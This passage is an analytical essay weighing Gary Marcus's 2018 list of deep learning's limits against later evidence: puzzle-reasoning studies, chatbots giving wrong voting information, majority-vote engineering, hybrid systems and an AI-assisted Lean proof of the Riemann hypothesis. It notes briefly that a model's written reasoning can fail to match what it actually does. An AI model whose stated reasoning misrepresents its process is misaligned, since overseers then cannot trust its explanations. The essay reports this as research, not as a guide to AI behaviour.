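- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model produced 25 samples at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of budget left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

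In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* "pretty devastating" and tied it to the argument about training data that he had been making since 1998. He also acknowledged a weakness in the paper: many people fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks too. He answered that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but it is a higher standard than the one in his 2018 paper, which mostly compared networks with people.

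Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet Apple had marked models down for not finding one. Long lists of moves also run into a model's output limit, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They got it right nearly every time, though he ran few trials.

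Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger sizes in a revised version. But his own figures count against his claim about output limits. He allows ten tokens, or pieces of words, for each move, so a budget of 64,000 has room for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, and most models had failed before nine disks. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues point out, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so a lack of space alone does not explain the failure.

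In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, it took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It also had little trouble with small puzzles and a boat for two, where most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the output limit by asking for a fixed number of moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks.

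Small, random slips would explain part of this pattern. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes a solution of L moves without error with probability pᴸ. With p at 0.99, it would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks almost never. A small, constant error rate therefore produces a sudden collapse, so the collapse does not show that a model lacks the rule. But a constant error rate cannot explain the whole pattern. The rate at eight disks, about one error every 40 moves, would have Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving five disks less than half the time. It solved five almost every time, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

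The same arithmetic weakens a retest from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues), which tried six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but average success fell steeply between the third and fourth levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real reasoning, but the formula in their paper predicts an abrupt fall in either case.

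Utsho and colleagues' sudoku results look doubtful as well, since nearly every model failed at every level. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five normal examples of a sudoku game called Solo and four of the five hard ones. Utsho and colleagues marked wrong any answer that broke a strict format, which may account for some of the difference. But GPT-5 did show the collapse in four other games from the same collection, Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa, where it solved every normal example and none of the hard ones.

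The second limit has changed form. The 1997 network never produced the missing digit. An LLM can state the rule for the Tower of Hanoi, write a program that applies it to any number of disks, and follow it for dozens of moves before making an illegal move, such as putting a large disk on a small one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these are failures of execution, not reasoning. That fits most of the evidence, but a system that represented the rule the way a computer program does would not make errors more often as the number of disks grew. All the models in these puzzle tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 can probably solve larger puzzles before they start to fail.

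### Opacity, change, trust and engineering

The fifth limit, lack of transparency, still holds. Reasoning models appear to have made some progress by writing out their steps in plain language, but those steps are not a reliable guide. Marcus cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that the written reasoning does not always correspond to what a model does, and that a wrong answer can follow reasoning that looks correct. A right answer can also come with reasoning that fails to support it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly all the real riddles right but gave reasoning that justified the answer in only 89.3% of cases. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. Shojaee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude and DeepSeek models because OpenAI's did not reveal their reasoning, and they had no access to the internal workings of the closed models.

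The eighth limit, that deep learning assumes a stable world, has become a problem of keeping models up to date. An LLM's weights reflect the world as it was when training ended. Developers address this by letting the model search the web or by putting recent documents in its prompt, with mixed success. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that researchers had put real voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of her report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

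This is better evidence for the ninth limit, untrustworthy answers, than most of what Marcus had in 2018. His examples with school buses and stop signs were mostly designed to fool the systems, whereas this test used ordinary questions. Reliability also varied by product. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

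A model can also be unreliable across repeated attempts at the same question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) put 100 research-level mathematics questions to Claude Opus 4.7, 20 times each. The model solved 44 of them at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were correct. It solved 19 of those 44 in no more than three of the 20 attempts. Two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have solved 85 and 91 of the questions, but a count of solved questions does not show how likely a single answer is to be correct.

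Marcus's tenth complaint was that engineers could not build dependable systems out of deep learning. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way to do it for one task. They split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a separate call to an LLM, which received the current position and returned one move and the next position. For every move they collected answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

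1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move drops to about one in 96 million. They also threw out answers with warning signs, such as a broken format. They finished the whole puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small model that did not reason before answering.

The guarantee holds only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, showed that this condition fails in Checker Jumping. The models rarely erred at most steps, but at a few "hard steps" o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so further votes only confirmed the mistake. The hard steps differed between models, so an engineer who switches models has to find them again. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model look eight moves ahead and combining overlapping predictions. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning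 setting, then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves. In both studies, people had worked out the solution method and divided the task into steps. Engineers can now make an LLM dependable where they can do that, but most of the work they want from it is harder to divide this way.

| Limit in the 2018 paper | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Needs too much data | Changed form: training still does, but models learn from a few examples in a prompt |
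| 2. Shallow, transfers poorly | Changed form: models apply rules to new cases but slip as tasks grow |
| 3. No natural grasp of hierarchy | Largely overtaken, except over long chains |
| 4. Struggles with open-ended inference | Overtaken as stated |
| 5. Not transparent | Stands; written reasoning is an unreliable guide |
| 6. Poor use of prior knowledge | Largely overtaken, through text and not built-in rules |
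| 7. Cannot tell causes from correlations | Unsettled: models explain known causes, but that may be recall |
| 8. Assumes a stable world | Changed form: weights go out of date, and search helps only in part |
| 9. Answers not fully trustworthy | Stands, with error rates that vary widely by product |
| 10. Hard to engineer with | Stands, except for tasks that engineers can split into checkable steps |

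## How did the paper shape Marcus's later criticism, and do today's systems bear him out?

In 2018 Marcus wrote mainly about networks that learn from labelled examples. Since then he has written mostly about LLMs, but his remedy is still to combine networks with symbols. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the case to general readers and gave more weight to reliability, as the subtitle, *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, suggests. In *The Next Decade in AI* he expanded the 2018 proposals into a research programme. He called for hybrid systems, a large store of prior knowledge, better reasoning, and "cognitive models" that keep track of people, objects and events.

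### Scaling and the wall

The first heading of the 2018 paper was "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" Marcus returned to the question in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay for Nautilus in which he criticized scaling. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably as they learned from more data, and many people concluded that larger models would eventually reach general intelligence.

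Marcus objected that Kaplan's curves measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the "scaling laws" were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He thought this might already be happening, and cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

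Marcus's main evidence for symbols came from a contest in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In the contest, which ended in December 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so players cannot rely on memorised moves, which makes it a good example of the extrapolation problem. But the contest compared methods, not model sizes, so it is weak evidence about scaling.

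Marcus was right that an observed trend need not continue, but wrong to suggest that progress in reasoning and common sense was close to its limit. Models improved greatly at both over the next four years, though developers also changed how they trained them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ridiculed the essay a month after it appeared. Marcus recalls in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* that Altman called him a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that, after a later dispute, Altman wrote that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest".

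The blogger Scott Alexander gave a better answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointing out that most of the GPT errors Marcus had listed soon disappeared in newer models. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no sign that the underlying problem had gone away. That position is hard to test, because any remaining error seems to confirm it. Predictions about where errors will remain are easier to test, and Marcus's have been fairly accurate for long, exact tasks like the Tower of Hanoi.

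In March 2024, Marcus graded his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but marked nearly every claim "still true" or "pending". Several of these were easy to get right over two years, such as his doubts that AI would replace radiologists or that household robots were close. He said he would have changed little except the title, which he wanted to soften slightly to make clear that progress in some directions need not mean progress in all. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he describes the essay as suggesting that deep learning "might be approaching a wall", which is close to the 2018 paper's wording and easier to defend than the essay's title.

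He next reviewed the essay in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He conceded that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", meaning the OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports, but otherwise thought it had been "bang on". By then he was defending a narrower claim, that "pure scaling" of LLMs would not produce AGI, and he saw the new reasoning models as support for it because their developers had needed more than scale.

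When OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year, Marcus called it an "immense disappointment" and took it as confirmation of diminishing returns. Fourteen months later OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so any plateau was short. Marcus can still say that developers got past it with new training methods, but most of those methods are also deep learning.

### What counts as a hybrid

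Marcus now says that the best AI systems are the neurosymbolic hybrids he asked for. His 2025 review had already called DeepSeek's R1 neurosymbolic because of its "rule-based reward system". DeepSeek's engineers used simple rules during training to check the model's answers to some kinds of problem. But the finished model is a neural network like other LLMs and does not contain those rules. If using a program to check answers during training makes a system neurosymbolic, then the 2012 ImageNet network nearly qualifies too, because an ordinary program compared its answers with the labels.

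Marcus has a better argument about tools. A model with a code interpreter can write a short program, have ordinary software run it, and use the result. In a 2025 essay, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI by relying on such tools. In 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the LLM. Claude Code reads a project's files, writes code, runs it, and uses the error messages to correct its mistakes. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he found it "genuinely impressive" but wrote that it still makes plenty of mistakes and cannot be trusted.

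An obvious objection is that Marcus has retreated to a weaker claim. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no general solution to its main problem and that AGI would need "entirely different sorts of tools". Programmers already had code interpreters by then. Nearly everything new in Claude Code, including how it understands a request, plans the work and writes the program, comes from a trained network. Hardly any deep learning researchers in 2018 would have denied that a network could usefully call a calculator.

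The 2018 paper shows that Marcus did not invent the broad definition after the fact. Its list of "tentative steps towards integration" includes "neural programming with discrete operations", a reference to Neural Programmer, a 2016 system that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped design. The system relied on a simple form of tool use, in which a network answered questions about a table by choosing from built-in operations, such as counting rows, that a program then carried out.

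But Marcus also wrote in 2018 that deep learning "excels at perceptual classification", while symbolic systems "excel at inference and abstraction". He described much the same division of work in a later interview with Communications of the ACM, likening LLMs to fast, reflexive thinking and classical AI to deliberate reasoning. Claude Code divides the work differently. Its network identifies the problem, breaks it into parts, chooses a method and writes that method as code. An interpreter then executes the code exactly, which the network cannot do reliably over thousands of steps. The network therefore does most of the inference, the job Marcus thought it was unsuited to. He was right that the best systems would need exact symbolic computation, but he underestimated how much reasoning a network could learn.

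His strongest recent example, which is closer to the design he had in mind, is an experiment by Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University. They compared two ways of making a robot solve the Tower of Hanoi. One used vision-language-action models, which are related to LLMs and turn images and instructions directly into movements. The other was a hybrid that used a neural network to recognise patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the moves. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four blocks, a task new to both approaches, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

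The gap between the hybrid and the neural model with three blocks is convincing, and so are the energy figures. The four-block result adds less than it seems to, because the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 15. If every move had carried the same risk as before, the neural model's success rate would have fallen to about 10% anyway. The hybrid's would have fallen to about 90%, so its actual score of 78% means it made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. Marcus points out that Duggan's team built the system for this one purpose, whereas he wants a general system that can work out what each problem needs. He calls the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point". So far, LLMs with tools are the general systems that come closest to what he wants.

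### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test of the same question. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version of it. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. As Aaronson (2026) puts it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error of roughly √n at most.

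They released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so explicitly that a computer can check every step. A small program called a kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, the community that maintains Lean and its library, mathlib, confirmed the result. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the community had run several independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis.

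In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), written two days after the announcement, Marcus called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people were misreading it. He argued that AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months. The proof had also depended on Lean, which he called symbolic AI, and on mathlib's more than two million lines of mathematics, built by hundreds of people or more. Fields such as medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

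Alpöge's own account supports the first point only in part, because he supplied the direction but Claude contributed at least one of the central ideas. In the statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he had set Claude to combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and had found the right setting in which to apply them to the primes. From then on, he says, "Claude far outpaced me". He credits Claude with a step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. An older argument by Sergei Stepanov had proved a related result using multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

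Not all such work needed months of expert help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI's models produced most of the October results from a single prompt each.

Marcus's claim about the checker was better supported. Aaronson wrote that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Nobody could have read this proof in its first form, so without Lean there would have been little reason to believe it. But Lean mostly checked the argument. Although it can fill in routine steps, it did not produce the strategy. As with Claude Code, the network did much of the inference and the symbolic system made the work exact.

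The human-written mathlib library also contributed less than Marcus implied. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the released proof was about seven times the size of mathlib. Only 6.6% of the proof was needed for the final argument. The rest built up background theory, much of which Alpöge and Claude had to add because mathlib had never contained it.

Marcus had also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and was "hardly elegant". Within days Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, again working with Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, which Jay estimates at fewer than 1,300 pages. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead. An ordinary computer can check the new version in an hour or two, while the original took a powerful computer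 21 hours. The rewrite largely answers the complaint about length, though mathematicians may still need years to absorb the ideas.

Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, thinks the achievement extends beyond mathematics, because mathematical ability has much in common with the skills needed for AI research, and AI has also made large advances in programming and cybersecurity. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams leaves open the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

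Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect the most progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how many tasks that includes. It includes a lot of programming, so Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is a poor comparison for Claude, a general-purpose model that people use for many kinds of work. But computers can't check the answers to most questions in medicine, law or business, and in the autumn of 2026 chatbots were still making mistakes about how to vote.

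Marcus's forecasting record here is mixed. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and they have. But Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus called it "misleading" for an OpenAI employee to suggest that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The announcement surprised many others as well as Marcus. Days before it, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035.

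Less than two weeks later, his argument about human guidance became weaker still. On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must map some smaller subspace into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. The paper constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. It is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

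An internal Claude model found the argument for a claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. An independent rebuild of the formal version passed three Lean kernels, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Specialists can also read the five-page proof themselves, so the case for it does not rest on Lean alone. Marcus had written that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the process. This result removes that reason for saying AGI hasn't arrived, though it does not show that it has.

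### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has staked money on a broader test. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks and bet on how many AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are:

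- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
- do the same with a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
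- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The questions about films and the new video games come almost directly from the tests that Marcus proposed in 2018. The bet still has a year to run. AI is closest to the last task, as the Lean proofs of 2026 show, and the invariant subspace result makes the task about discoveries look much less remote than it did in 2024. But Marcus needs only three failures to win, and the list includes two literary prizes. Mowshowitz (2026), who is otherwise deeply impressed by the progress of AI models, says in *AI #196* that they remain "remarkably bad" at writing. If they fall short on both the books and the screenplays, a single invented fact or legal case could be the third failure Marcus needs.

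### Regulation

In the 2018 paper, Marcus mentioned fears "of the apocalyptic variety" only in passing and said they still seemed to be science fiction for now. He has since campaigned for government oversight. In May 2023 he testified to the US Senate alongside Altman and called for an agency to regulate AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump met technology executives amid growing concern about companies losing control of their models. The same day, in the PBS News interview *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus argued against leaving safety to the companies alone.

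Marcus's support for regulation does not depend on believing that AGI is near. An unreliable system can do serious harm without being generally intelligent if companies give it access to people's computers, money or medical records. The 2018 paper already contained most of that argument in its warnings that nobody could fully trust deep learning's answers or guarantee how it would behave in new circumstances.
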